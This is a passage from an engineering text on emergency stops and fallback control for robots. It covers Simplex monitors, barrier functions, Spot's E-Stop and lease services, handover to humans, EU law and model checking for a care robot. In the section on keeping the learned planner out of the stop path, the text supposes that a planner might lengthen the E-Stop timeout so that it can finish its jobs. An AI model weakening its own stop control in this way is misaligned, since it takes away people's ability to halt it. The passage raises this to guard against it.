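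How well this works depends on how accurately the engineers describe the states from which the fallback can recover. If they assume the worst possible floor, the robot will stop needlessly on a good one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) addresses this with software that constructs the safe regions of several candidate controllers for the current context. Another approach is to calculate in real time where the robot could be in the next few moments. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, describes a system by Musau and colleagues that does this for a robot with a learned controller.

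A Simplex monitor normally gives control back to the main controller once the system has recovered. That is reasonable after a near miss with a wall, but not after a human stop command, because the care robot would set off again as soon as its path was clear. After a stop command, the monitor should give control back only when somebody restarts the robot.

Fail-safe planning checks the emergency manoeuvre before the robot needs it. Pek and Althoff (2020) applied this to driverless cars in *Fail-safe motion planning for online verification of autonomous vehicles using convex optimization*. In general terms, each plan combines a short stretch of normal driving with a manoeuvre that leads from the end of that stretch to a safe state. While the vehicle drives the normal stretch, the planner looks for the next plan. The vehicle continues if the planner finds one that passes the check, and otherwise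 carries out the manoeuvre it already has. It can therefore always reach a safe state, as long as its first plan included such a manoeuvre and the predictions hold. For the care robot, the manoeuvre would have to include the arm and the handle as well as the wheels.

A backup control barrier function intervenes gradually. In *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Chen, Jankovic and colleagues explain that while the robot is running, the software simulates what would happen if a fixed backup policy took over immediately. The robot's current state counts as safe if the simulated robot avoids every hazard and, by a set time, reaches a small region where the backup policy can keep it indefinitely. *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (2023) calls this region the backup safe set. For the care robot's wheels, this would be standing still with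 the brakes on.

The rug makes a simple example. Let d be the distance to it, v the robot's speed, and a the deceleration under the backup policy. The safety margin is h = d − v²/(2a), the distance that would remain after braking. The software then accepts the main controller's acceleration u only if the margin doesn't shrink too quickly:

dh/dt ≥ −αh, which here means u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

The designer chooses α, which sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. With a = 0.5, v = 0.5 and α = 1 per second, a robot 1 metre from the rug may still accelerate at up to 0.25 metres per second squared. At 0.5 metres it must decelerate at 0.25 or more, and at 0.25 metres it must brake fully. The person at the handle feels the robot slow down gradually, which is better than a sudden switch.

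The backup policy determines how much freedom the robot has. Chen and colleagues found that, for many practical problems, a good policy yields a safe set close to the largest possible one. An overly cautious policy makes the robot stop for hazards it could easily have avoided. The calculation requires an accurate estimate of the robot's state, but *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the guarantees to cases where that estimate has errors.

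PX4, autopilot software for drones, uses a much simpler scheme. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* ranks actions in order of severity: warning, holding position, returning home, landing, stopping the motors, and "flight termination", which can release a parachute. Users choose an action for each fault. If a drone is set to return home after losing its remote control and to land after losing its ground station, and it loses both, it lands because landing ranks higher. For most faults, the drone first holds its position for a few seconds so the pilot can step in by switching modes. Moving the control sticks has no effect during this pause.

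When a drone on an autonomous flight loses its position estimate, it tries to return home. If it lacks the data for that, it tries to land, and if it has no position estimate at all, it descends. This pattern is useful for other robots because each step needs less information than the one before.

The manual describes a failsafe that sends the drone home when it has just enough flight time left to get there. This failsafe may never trigger if nobody has entered the battery's capacity, which is unset by default, and the pilot gets no warning that it is inactive. A geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area, triggers only after the drone has crossed it, so PX4 offers a second boundary inside the first. The gap between them should be at least v²/(2a), or 24 metres for a drone that flies at 12 metres per second (v) and brakes at 3 metres per second squared (a).

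The ranking is based on how drastic an action is, not how safe it is in a particular place. Landing outranks returning home, even if the drone is above a motorway. The kill switch is the clearest example, because it stops the motors immediately and a drone in flight falls. PX4 does provide a simulation where users can try out combinations of faults and see which action takes priority.

### Choosing a fallback from the scene

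None of these designs can detect a fire at a landing site unless somebody has programmed a test for it, so several research groups have used language or vision models to choose the fallback.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system tested on drones. A fast component converts each observation into a list of numbers and compares it with those from earlier, uneventful operation. If none are similar, a slower language model assesses whether the unusual observation is dangerous and, if it is, selects one of several prepared recovery regions, such as an open field.

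A model that takes seconds to answer could easily answer too late. After an alarm, AESOP's planner therefore looks for trajectories, one to each recovery region, that share the same first K steps, where K is the longest time the model may need. This keeps every region reachable while the model is answering, and usually makes the drone slow down. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the selected region within a fixed time of the alarm if the planner's model of the drone's motion is right and the answer arrives within K steps.

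In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the region that the language model had selected. A planner that ignored the model's response time succeeded in 23% of the scenarios, and one that looked for an escape only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%. These results do not show whether the selected region was the right one, which Sinha and colleagues leave for further analysis. In a separate test on descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning correctly called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and wrongly called for one in 10% of the harmless ones.

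The simulation also assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. When Sinha and colleagues queried GPT-4 over a network from their drone's computer, step-by-step answers took 18.9 seconds on average. At its average speed of 2.5 metres per second, the drone would fly 47 metres in that time. For their flights, they used the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered in 3.1 seconds. Current models may well be faster and more accurate, but a designer still has to measure the delay on the actual robot and plan for a lost connection.

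*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that avoids most of the delay by doing the slow reasoning in advance. During normal flight, it uses a vision model to identify possible landing places, which takes about 6 seconds, and a reasoning model to list what could go wrong, which takes 4 to 16 seconds. It stores both results. When the alarm comes, it needs only 0.01 seconds to assess whether a place is hazardous and 1.3 seconds on average to plan a route around the hazards. The drone still needs something safe to do while the route is being planned.

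In simulated flights over a city, FORTRESS found a safe route to a roof more than 90% of the time. In the other cases, every roof had a hazard on it. The system treats hazards as stationary circles of fixed size, so it could fail to avoid a crowd walking across a car park.

FORTRESS's ability to recognise hazards varied more. Ganai and colleagues tested it with a four-legged robot in a room under construction, where a person on a ladder was a hazard but a ladder alone was not. The best text model they tried recognised 82% of the unsafe scenes and 98% of the safe ones. Two others, which had done better in synthetic tests with boats and cars, recognised only 59% and 51% of the unsafe scenes. When they used OpenAI's o4-mini to judge each scene as the robot encountered it, it recognised every unsafe scene but only 70% of the safe ones, and it was much slower. FORTRESS with its best text model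 has the higher average of the two rates, 90% to 85%. But if walking into a hazard is much worse than avoiding a harmless spot, o4-mini's errors are preferable.

A boat moves slowly enough for a large model to help choose its route. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, give a vision-language model a camera image marked with several short, numbered routes, all in open water. The model picks one or holds the boat's position, and a remote operator can override it with a joystick at any time. On 40 harbour scenes, its choices matched people's judgements better than rules based on geometry alone, and it kept the boat further from fires. Models that answered in under 10 seconds interpreted the scenes nearly as well as slower ones. That is fast enough to be useful, because operators of automated inland vessels may need more than 20 seconds to take over,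 according to evidence the paper cites. Christensen and colleagues also ran the full system on a real boat, but one boat and 40 scenes are too few to estimate how often the model would choose badly.

A chooser can also go wrong because its picture of the scene is out of date. *When World Models Lie* (2026) tested this with a robot arm that carries a tomato in a dustpan and tips it into a bin. When the arm's monitors received old observations, an existing method called UNISafe reacted too weakly, probably because an old picture of a normal scene still looks normal. The paper's own method becomes more pessimistic when its predictions stop matching what happens, and it usually engaged the fallback before the tomato left the pan. Putting a timestamp on every picture would be a simple additional safeguard and would also reveal the three-second delay on the relative's camera.

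### Fixed and context-dependent fallbacks

Engineers can check a fixed stop thoroughly because it is the same every time, and it doesn't depend on the robot understanding the scene. But stopping is sometimes wrong, as when Waymo's taxis stood at darkened junctions. A fallback that depends on context could have moved them. However, Cruise's software used such a fallback after a collision in San Francisco, and because it had misclassified the impact, it drove off with a person under the car. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey with criteria for judging whether robots are ready for industry, calls for both a pre-defined safe state and a robot that selects the most appropriate recovery behaviour.

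Which approach makes fewer errors depends on how often the fixed stop is wrong. Suppose it is wrong in a share p of cases, and a language model overrides it in 89% of those cases and in 10% of the rest. These are GPT-4's rates from the air-taxi test, used here as an illustration. The model is then wrong in a share 0.11p + 0.10(1 − p) of cases, which is less than p only if p is above about 10%. If the fixed stop is wrong 5% of the time, using the model would double the number of errors.

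The errors may not be equally bad, though. Suppose that staying put when the robot should move, for instance in smoke, causes 10 units of harm, and moving needlessly causes 1. With p at 5%, the average harm is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for the fixed stop and 0.05 × 0.11 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.15 for the model. So a context-dependent fallback can be worth having despite more frequent errors if the designer can keep the harm from needless moves low, but that harm is not low after a collision.

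Layered designs try to get the benefits of both. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a ladder of four responses for a robot that has no acceptable action left: brake, reverse to the last state in which it had one, look for a new plan, and ask a human operator to take over. The robot is meant to try them in order until one succeeds. Taken literally, this rule means the robot would never get past braking, because the design assumes that braking is safe from every state in which the robot may operate. The ladder makes more sense if the robot brakes first and then works out what to do next. The paper also recommends reporting how often a robot uses each response, since a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops is useless.

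This arrangement suits the care robot because slowing the wheels, setting down the tea and keeping the handle rigid are the right actions in nearly every emergency. The robot can do all three without a language model, then use the model to decide whether to stay. A thought experiment with five faults shows where the layers help.

| Situation | Fixed stop only | Language model only | Fixed stop, then model |
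|---|---|---|---|
| There is smoke in the hallway | Stays in the smoke | Leads the person out | Stops for 3 seconds, then leads the person out |
| The model takes 19 seconds to answer | Unaffected | Rolls on for 9.5 metres | Waits at a standstill |
| The model mistakes steam from the tea for smoke | Unaffected | Hurries the person to the door | Offers to go to the door, and the person can decline |
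| The camera picture has frozen | Stops using its wheel sensors | Chooses from an old picture | Stops, then rejects the picture because of its timestamp |
| No monitor detects the rug | Hits the rug | Hits the rug | Hits the rug |

The layered version does at least as well as the others except for the 3 seconds it loses in the smoke. It doesn't help with the rug, because every version depends on something noticing the danger. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that two detectors can have similar accuracy scores in tests even though one raises the alarm too late for intervention to help. A designer should therefore check how many alarms come in time as well as how many are correct.

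Layers also don't help if the robot can leave the fixed stop too easily, as the Cruise car did after a twentieth of a second. Before moving again, the robot should have to wait a minimum time and pass a check by a sensor other than the one that misread the scene.

Bipeds have no simple stop to use as a last fallback. *Physical AI* recommends choosing fallbacks that don't rely on the components that have failed, but this is hard for a biped because its first response has to be a controlled step or crouch. Engineers would have to check that manoeuvre far more thoroughly than they would a wheeled robot's brake.

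## How a stop command reaches the robot and who controls it next

An exit routine starts only when a stop command reaches the controller that runs it, and the restaurant staff in Cupertino couldn't send one in time. A designer has to make sure the command gets from a person to the motors quickly, and then decide who may set the robot moving again.

### From the hand to the motors

A wired emergency stop halts the robot by breaking a circuit. While the robot runs, current flows through closed contacts inside the button, and pressing the button forces them apart. A cut cable or a loose plug also interrupts the current, so the robot stops for those faults too.

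Most designs use two separate circuits because a contact can weld shut. A safety controller, a small computer reserved for this job, monitors both circuits and stops the robot if either one opens. If only one opens, the controller also prevents a restart, because the other has probably failed. The safety controller acts on the drives, the electronics that feed current to the motors, and can perform a category 0 or a category 1 stop.

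The care robot needs a category 1 stop with a time limit. Lowering the tea takes 3 seconds, and at 3.5 seconds the safety controller cuts the power and lets the brakes clamp, whether or not the arm has finished. This gives the fallback controller time to end each task properly, but a fault in it can't delay the stop.

An emergency stop requires somebody to act, whereas an enabling switch lets the robot move only while a person holds the switch in. Technicians use these switches when they work inside an industrial robot's fence. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires this type of sustained-action control when an operator has to run hazardous functions with a guard removed.

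Enabling switches usually have three positions, and only the middle one permits motion. A frightened person may let go or clench their fist, and nobody can predict which, so the switch stops the robot in both cases. A switch with only two positions would keep the robot moving if the person clenched. After a clench, the three-position switch stays off as the fingers relax back through the middle position, so the person has to release it completely before starting again.

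A switch that must be held half-pressed would suit a carer who drives the care robot by remote control. It's a poor fit for the user, who may have arthritis and be unable to hold the switch long enough to get down a hallway.

### Why silence has to count as a stop

A radio remote has no wire to break, so it usually sends the robot permission to move many times a second. If it sent a message only when somebody pressed "stop", a flat battery or a thick wall could block that message and the robot would keep moving. Pressing "stop" ends the permission and also sends an explicit command. The robot stops when permission no longer arrives, even if the explicit command gets lost. If the Beijing humanoid did lose its connection, it apparently lacked a working rule of this kind.

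A robot that stops when messages cease reacts more slowly to a lost link than to a stop command. Suppose the remote sends ten messages a second and the care robot stops after missing five in a row. A stop command that gets through arrives within 0.1 seconds, so the robot travels up to 5 centimetres before it starts to brake and up to 30 centimetres in all. If the link fails, the robot travels 25 centimetres before it starts to brake and 50 in all.

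A shorter timeout would reduce this distance but cause more false alarms. If the link loses 5% of messages at random, it will lose two in a row about 86 times an hour, but five in a row only about once in four days of continuous use. Waiting for five lost messages instead of two lets the robot travel 15 centimetres further, which seems worthwhile. In practice losses come in bursts, for instance when somebody carries the remote behind a wall, so a designer should measure them in real homes.

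Losing the network link should end the robot's permission to drive, but it shouldn't switch off everything. The care robot's handle, for example, must stay rigid even when the Wi-Fi fails. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on making robots safe to deploy, recommends that a robot without a network keep its local functions for balance, braking and supporting loads.

### The E-Stop on Spot

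Spot, a four-legged robot made by the American company Boston Dynamics, shows how these ideas work in a commercial product, because the company publishes the details for programmers. According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, programs outside the robot must keep confirming that they can reach it. Each such program is an "endpoint", and it sends one of three stop levels:

- CUT turns off power to the motors immediately.
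- SETTLE_THEN_CUT makes the robot try to stop and sit down before the power goes off.
- NONE means that the endpoint has no objection to the motors having power. It doesn't turn them on.

The first two levels resemble stop categories 0 and 1. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that cutting power abruptly makes Spot drop, and advises programmers to use the gentler level where possible.

To set up the service, a program first sends a configuration listing the endpoints the robot should expect and the longest time each may go without checking in. The endpoints then register and begin checking in. Spot allows motor power only if the configuration is valid, every listed endpoint has registered and checked in with NONE, and no check-in is overdue. If an endpoint misses a check-in, the robot turns off motor power.

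Each check-in also has to answer a challenge. The robot sends a number, and the endpoint returns it with every binary digit flipped, so 0110 becomes 1001. A frozen program that repeats its last message will get the next number wrong, and a wrong answer doesn't reset the timer. The first check-in always fails because the endpoint hasn't received a number yet, and programmers can ignore that error.

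The challenge proves that the link works and that a working program is at the other end. It can't serve as a password, because the rule for answering is public. It also doesn't show that anyone is paying attention, since a tablet in a drawer answers as promptly as one in the operator's hand.

The protection this gives depends on the configuration. Up to version 3.2 of its software, Spot could not power its motors without the service. Since version 3.3, released in June 2023 according to Motion and Mechatronics' *What's New in Spot Release 3.3* (2023), the robot can run without it, and a configuration may list no endpoints at all. The software has since reached at least version 4.1.1, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes*, so the newer rule applies to it. Perhaps the company wanted to allow autonomous inspections in places where the operator's link would keep dropping. But its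 overview of the robot's services still describes a configuration with "at least one" endpoint, and an engineer who read only that page could wrongly assume that the robot always has this protection.

The timeout can also be very long. For the one endpoint whose communication the robot's firmware checks, the limit is 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours and 12 minutes. That is close to the largest number a 16-bit counter can hold, so it probably reflects the hardware rather than a judgement about what is safe. A care robot with the same timeout could roll almost 33 kilometres at 0.5 metres per second after losing contact with its carer's tablet. Anyone assessing such a robot should ask what timeout it actually uses, because an E-Stop with a long timeout may not stop the robot soon enough when contact is lost.

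A configuration can also require several endpoints. DroneDeploy, a company that integrates Spot into inspection systems, describes one set-up that needs only the operator's tablet and another that needs both a software agent and a second program. With two endpoints, either one can stop the robot, but the robot also stops if either link fails. If each link drops out once every four days, the robot stops needlessly about every two days.

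Changing the configuration removes the robot's registered endpoints and has the same effect as a CUT from one of them, so a standing Spot will fall. A program with permission to change the configuration can also set a longer timeout. Far fewer people and programs should therefore have this permission than have permission to press "stop".

### Who holds the controls

Spot uses a "lease" to determine whose commands it follows. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* describes a lease as ownership of the robot for commanding it. Each part of the robot can have only one owner at a time. A lease on the body covers every part, and programs can split it into leases for the arm, the gripper and the legs. The owner keeps the lease by sending regular signals. If the signals stop for long enough, the lease becomes "stale" and another program may acquire it. The first owner gets it back if it returns before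 that happens.

A stale lease lets others take control of the robot but doesn't stop it. Either the E-Stop or the commands themselves must do that. Boston Dynamics recommends that a program send short commands and keep renewing them, so that the robot stops if the program fails.

The robot compares lease numbers to decide which command is current. Each new lease gets a higher first number, and an owner who delegates a job adds further numbers to make a sub-lease. A lease numbered [6, 1] is therefore newer than [5, 13], and [1, 2, 11] is newer than [1, 2, 10]. In the company's example, a program takes the lease from the operator's tablet and delegates it to Spot's navigation software, which delegates it again to the service that moves the legs. If the tablet then sends a command, the robot rejects it because the tablet's lease is older.

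This rule would help in the hallway. Suppose the relative with the delayed camera sends "forward", and the carer takes over before the command arrives. The robot rejects the command because the relative's lease is now out of date. Without the rule, the robot could still drive at the rug after the carer had taken over.

A lease doesn't prevent every conflict. If the carer holds the lease on the arm and the relative holds the lease on the wheels, the relative can drive off while the carer is using the arm to hand over the tea. A robot that people lean on would be safer if only one person at a time could command any part of it.

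The lease also can't show that its owner is fit to be in control. A program can take a lease by force, though Boston Dynamics reserves this for a human who knows what they are taking control from. The company is right to ask for that, but the lease's numbers don't show whether the person is awake, sober or looking at the right camera. The rules about role and judgement have to come from the model of appropriate human control, and the lease can help enforce that model's decisions.

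A stop command should work even if the person sending it doesn't hold the lease. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires that, where a machine has several control positions, using one blocks the others, "except for stop controls and emergency stops".

### Taking over after a stop

A person who takes over a robot needs to know what is going on, which is harder than it sounds for someone who was making lunch a moment ago. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a handover include the robot's current state, the hazard, the active task, the robot's limitations, the available actions and the time remaining. For the care robot, the message could be:

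"The user is leaning on the handle and can stand for about two more minutes. The wheels are locked because there is a rug 40 centimetres ahead, and the tea is on the tray. You can't see the floor near the wheels. You can reverse or call the neighbour."

The message takes about 20 seconds at an ordinary speaking speed. A robot that kept driving during the message would cover 10 metres, so it has to reach its safe state before the takeover begins. Evidence that operators of automated inland vessels may need more than 20 seconds to take over also supports this order. If the relative spends 20 seconds listening and another 20 getting control, 80 seconds are left to help the user sit down. That is enough if the relative can reverse the robot to a chair, but not if the neighbour has to find a key.

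No single takeover time applies to all robots. The survey advises manufacturers to measure it under realistic workloads and connections. Designers can then compare the slow takeovers, not the average, with how long the safe state lasts.

The transfer also needs a clear end. Otherwise, the carer may assume that the relative has taken over while the relative thinks the carer is still in charge, leaving nobody in control. The robot can avoid this by asking the new controller to accept control and keeping its wheels locked until they do. The survey recommends recording who or what had control, when it changed, what information supported the change, and whether the recipient took over. After an accident, these records would help show whether a relative ignored a warning or never received it.

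### Releasing a stop and starting again

Releasing a stop and starting the robot should be two separate actions. Somebody may twist the button out to see whether it is stuck, or knock it while helping the user up. If that restarted the wheels, the robot could run over the person who was helping. Under the Machinery Regulation, a stop command must last until somebody deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must only permit a restart, not cause one. Spot works the same way. When an endpoint changes its level back to NONE, the motors are allowed to have power, but a program must send a separate command to turn them on.

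The regulation lets a machine in automatic mode restart without human intervention if this creates no hazard. That is reasonable for a cleaning robot that paused to let a cat pass, but it would be unwise for the care robot, because the person who made it stop may now be holding on to it.

The person who stopped the robot often knows the reason but may not be the right person to restart it. In the hallway, that person is a visitor who can't operate the robot and may have gone home. The carer can operate it but may not know about the rug. The robot could therefore tell whoever wants to restart it where the stop came from and what the person who stopped it said, for instance "a visitor at the front door called stop". It should then require whoever is restarting it to check the floor first.

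Restarting a robot from another room needs more care. Under the Machinery Regulation, an operator at each control position must be able to make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or the machine must be unable to start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and leave people time to get away or prevent the start. A warning doesn't much help someone who needs the robot's handle to step back. If a care robot is in contact with its user, only somebody in the room should restart the wheels, unless a camera gives a current view of the user's feet and the floor ahead.

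*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that before the robot resumes, somebody should have resolved the original problem and renewed the authority to operate. By that standard, a carer who clears the same stop three times without moving the rug hasn't resolved the problem. The robot could ask for help after the second stop.

### Keeping the learned planner out of the stop path

A language model that plans the robot's work should not be able to affect whether a stop command takes effect, because the model may be faulty, slow or easily manipulated. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that local protection against force and collisions remain independent of the task model, which shouldn't be able to override it directly. The same reasoning applies to a stop command from a person. Engineers can also test a button, a circuit and a braking routine far more thoroughly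 than a planner.

The care robot can still take context into account when it stops without the planner. Its exit routines need only a few facts, such as the load on the handle and whether the gripper is holding something, and simple sensors can supply those.

A spoken "stop" can't bypass learned software entirely, because the robot has to recognise the word. A small recogniser that detects only "stop" and a few similar words could send the command straight to the safety controller. It would sometimes make mistakes and might not recognise slurred speech at all, so the robot also needs a stop button.

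The separation can fail in less obvious ways. If the program that answers the E-Stop's challenges runs on the same computer as the planner, the check-ins show only that this computer is working, and they continue even if the carer's tablet drops off the network. If the planner can change the E-Stop's settings, it could also lengthen the timeout, perhaps because frequent stops prevent it from finishing its jobs. The program that answers for the carer should run on the carer's device, and the planner shouldn't have permission to change the E-Stop's settings.

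The planner needs a signal that the robot has stopped. Otherwise it may keep planning as if the tea were still on its way to the armchair, and its first command after the restart could make the empty gripper reach out to hand over a cup that is on the tray.

### Resisting abuse without making the stop harder to use

A hostile neighbour or bored grandchild might keep calling "stop". Designers have better defences against this than a passcode, and most of them involve what happens after the robot stops.

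The first is to make recovery quick. If only the carer can restart the robot and takes ten minutes to arrive, twenty needless stops delay the user by 200 minutes. If the user can clear a visitor's spoken stop after about 20 seconds with a deliberate press at the handle, the same twenty stops add up to less than 7 minutes. A stop from the red button could still require the carer to restart the robot. The drawback is that the user may dismiss a justified warning, but a visitor who has seen a turned-up rug can shout again.

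One approach is to require proof that a message permitting the robot to move is genuine, but let anyone who can reach the robot press its stop button. Each permission message should come from a known device and be recent, so that nobody can forge one or replay an old one.

The robot should accept stop commands over the internet only from paired phones, because an open channel would let strangers in other countries halt it. The carer can pair the relative's phone in advance, so this adds no delay in an emergency. If somebody misuses that phone, the carer can unpair it, and the button and the spoken command will still work for everyone in the house.

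Pairing doesn't help against someone who jams the radio. The robot can't tell jamming from a flat battery, so it has to stop in either case. But it could let a user who is able to supervise it continue at low speed with a wired control on the handle. An attacker outside the house would then inconvenience the user but no longer leave them waiting in the hallway for a long time.

A log of stops would help the carer see a pattern, such as fifteen stops from one tablet between four and five in the afternoon. The robot shouldn't respond to that pattern by ignoring the tablet on its own, because people may also stop a robot that often when it is badly adjusted.

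### Legal duties in the European Union

The rules quoted above from the Machinery Regulation don't fully apply yet. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, the EU regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its requirements suit a care robot well. An emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and where necessary it must trigger protective movements or allow them. The machine must not drop anything it is holding, and a failed wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. A designer can therefore defend a stop that takes 3 seconds to lower a cup of tea more easily than one that drops it.

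Where the circumstances and risks call for it, the regulation also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. It doesn't require an emergency stop on machines where one wouldn't reduce the risk, an exemption that might cover a machine doing chest compressions.

It is less certain whether the regulation covers a particular home robot. It excludes many household appliances that come under other EU product laws, and robot vacuum cleaners may well be among them. A robot that bears a person's weight is harder to classify and could also count as a medical device. Its maker has to settle the classification before relying on any of these rules.

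Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This is close to the BSI guide's recommendation but has the force of law. However, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the requirement and changed how it applies to machinery. The final text, from the Council of the European Union (2026), moves the Machinery Regulation to a list of product laws to which most of the AI Act, including Article 14, doesn't apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

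| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14 applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 14 applies to high-risk AI in products that the Act still covers directly; the matching rules for machinery must apply by this date |

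The Omnibus left medical devices among the products the AI Act covers directly, so a high-risk care robot sold as a medical device would come under Article 14 in August 2028. A model already on sale by then could stay on sale without meeting the new duties unless its design changed significantly.

The Social Europe opinion piece *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the change for leaving machinery in a two-year limbo without AI-specific duties. The dates only partly support this. AI in the other regulated products also has until August 2028, so machinery falls behind only if the Commission is late or writes weaker rules. The Machinery Regulation also requires that machines whose behaviour evolves by itself stay within their defined task and space, that people can correct them at all times, and that their software-based safety systems record safety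 decisions. These duties are narrower than the AI Act's, however, and it is fair to worry about what the future rules will contain because nobody has seen them.

Until those rules exist, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems has come out, and it covers quality management.

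Older standards cover the stop itself. ISO 13850 sets out design principles for emergency stops on machines, and ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and their installation. Both are voluntary, and following a standard creates a legal presumption of conformity only where the EU has listed it under the relevant law. ISO 10218 wasn't written for homes, so the maker of the care robot could borrow its ideas about enabling switches and restarts but would still have to find out whether a frail person can use them.

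## Verifying the software that brings the robot to a safe state

The maker of the care robot could call "stop" a hundred times, watch it set the tea down properly each time, and still miss a fault that needs a rare combination of tasks. That fault might first appear in somebody's home. Software verification, one of the checks in BS 8611's entry on human control, can cover every possible run if the program is small enough. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) explains how testing and formal proof complement each other. Testing can find bugs but can't show that there are none. A formal proof can show that a model of the robot has none, but not that the model is realistic.

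### Writing the requirement as formulas

Nobody can verify software against the phrase "reach safe state" alone, because it leaves open how soon and for how long. For the care robot, with its deadline of 3.5 seconds, a designer could write three statements in temporal logic, which RoboGuard also uses for its safety conditions:

| In words | In temporal logic |
|---|---|
| After any stop command, the robot is in a safe state within 3.5 seconds | □(stop → ◇≤3.5 safe) |
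| It stays there until an authorised reset | □((exit ∧ safe) → (safe W reset)) |
| No task can block the stop | □(stop → ○(exit W reset)) |

The words in the formulas stand for statements that are true or false at each moment. "Stop" is true when a stop command arrives, "reset" when somebody with the right to restart the robot does so, and "exit" while the exit routines control the motors. The symbols mean:

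- □: always, at every moment of every run
- ◇: now or at some later moment; ◇≤3.5 means within 3.5 seconds
- ○: at the next moment
- →: if the left side is true, the right side is too
- ∧: and
- W: the left side stays true until the right side becomes true, which may never happen

The third formula means that whenever a stop command arrives, the exit routines take control at the next moment and keep it until a reset. Tasks don't appear in the formulas because □ covers every combination of tasks the robot can get into.

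The designer also has to define "safe". For the care robot, it could mean that the wheels are stopped with the brakes on, the handle is rigid, any cup is on the tray, and no tea has spilled since the command. Without the condition about spilling, a robot that threw the cup across the hallway would count as safe.

The second formula is too strong, because the person at the handle will eventually tire. A more accurate version is safe W (reset ∨ expired), where ∨ means "or" and "expired" becomes true when the time for which the designer claims the state is safe runs out.

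A model can also easily pass the first and third formulas by accident. Both are true of a robot that never receives a stop command, so a model that leaves out the command in some states will pass without a check of how the robot responds to it there. The model therefore has to allow "stop" at every moment.

### Searching the 24 joint states by hand

A model checker is a program that tests a formula on every path through a model and returns a failing path if there is one. The care robot's three tasks have only 24 joint states, so a person could do the same check on paper.

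The search starts with the robot standing, its arm empty and nobody leaning. If only one thing can change at a time, the base can start driving, the arm can start reaching, or somebody can take the handle, which gives 3 new states. The next steps add 5, 6, 5, 3 and 1, so after six steps the search has visited all 24. In each state, the search issues a stop command and follows the robot for seven half-second steps, up to the deadline. The search covers at most 24 + 24 × 7 = 192 states.

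Suppose the first draft of the software cuts the power as soon as the wheels are at rest. The wheels and arm joints have brakes that clamp without power, but the gripper opens. The search then produces this failing run, which engineers call a counterexample:

| Step | Base | Arm | Power | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing | Empty | On | The robot is waiting |
| 2 | Standing | Reaching | On | The arm moves towards the tea |
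| 3 | Standing | Carrying | On | Somebody calls "stop" |
| 4 | Standing | Gripper open | Off | The wheels are already at rest, so the software cuts the power and the cup falls |

The first formula is false for this run because the tea is still spilled at the deadline. A search outwards from the starting state finds the shortest counterexample first, and this one occurs before the robot starts down the hallway. The draft fails in all 12 states in which the gripper holds the cup, so an engineer who tested the stop only with an empty gripper would have missed these failures.

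The designer fixes the draft by letting the software cut the power only when the wheels are at rest and the gripper is empty. The safety controller will still cut the power at 3.5 seconds if the arm jams, so the robot also needs a gripper that stays closed without power.

The designer then repeats the search. Suppose a reaching arm needs half a second to halt, and the base needs 2 seconds to clear a door sill and brake. The arm takes 3 seconds to lower a cup, but on a sill it has to wait until the base has stopped, because the jolt could spill the tea. These are the times from "stop" to the safe state, in seconds:

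| Base | Arm empty | Reaching | Carrying | Handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Driving | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Crossing a sill | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The times are the same whether or not somebody is leaning, so each of the two 5-second entries covers two joint states, and four joint states miss the deadline. The designer can make these four unreachable by requiring the robot to put the cup on its tray before crossing a sill and not to pick one up while crossing. The other 20 states pass.

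A thorough search also tries a reset at every moment, including those a tester might not think of. An impatient carer could easily press "reset" a second after "stop", while the arm is still lowering the cup. If the software accepts that reset, the robot may drive off and miss the deadline. The software should therefore accept a reset only once it has confirmed that the robot is in the safe state.

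### Priorities and interruptions in a home robot

Model checkers can handle much larger models than this one. In *The fridge door is open* (2014), Dixon, Webster and colleagues applied one to the Care-O-bot, a commercially available home robot with an arm and a tray. The robot worked in a suburban house near Hatfield, England, that the University of Hertfordshire had fitted with sensors.

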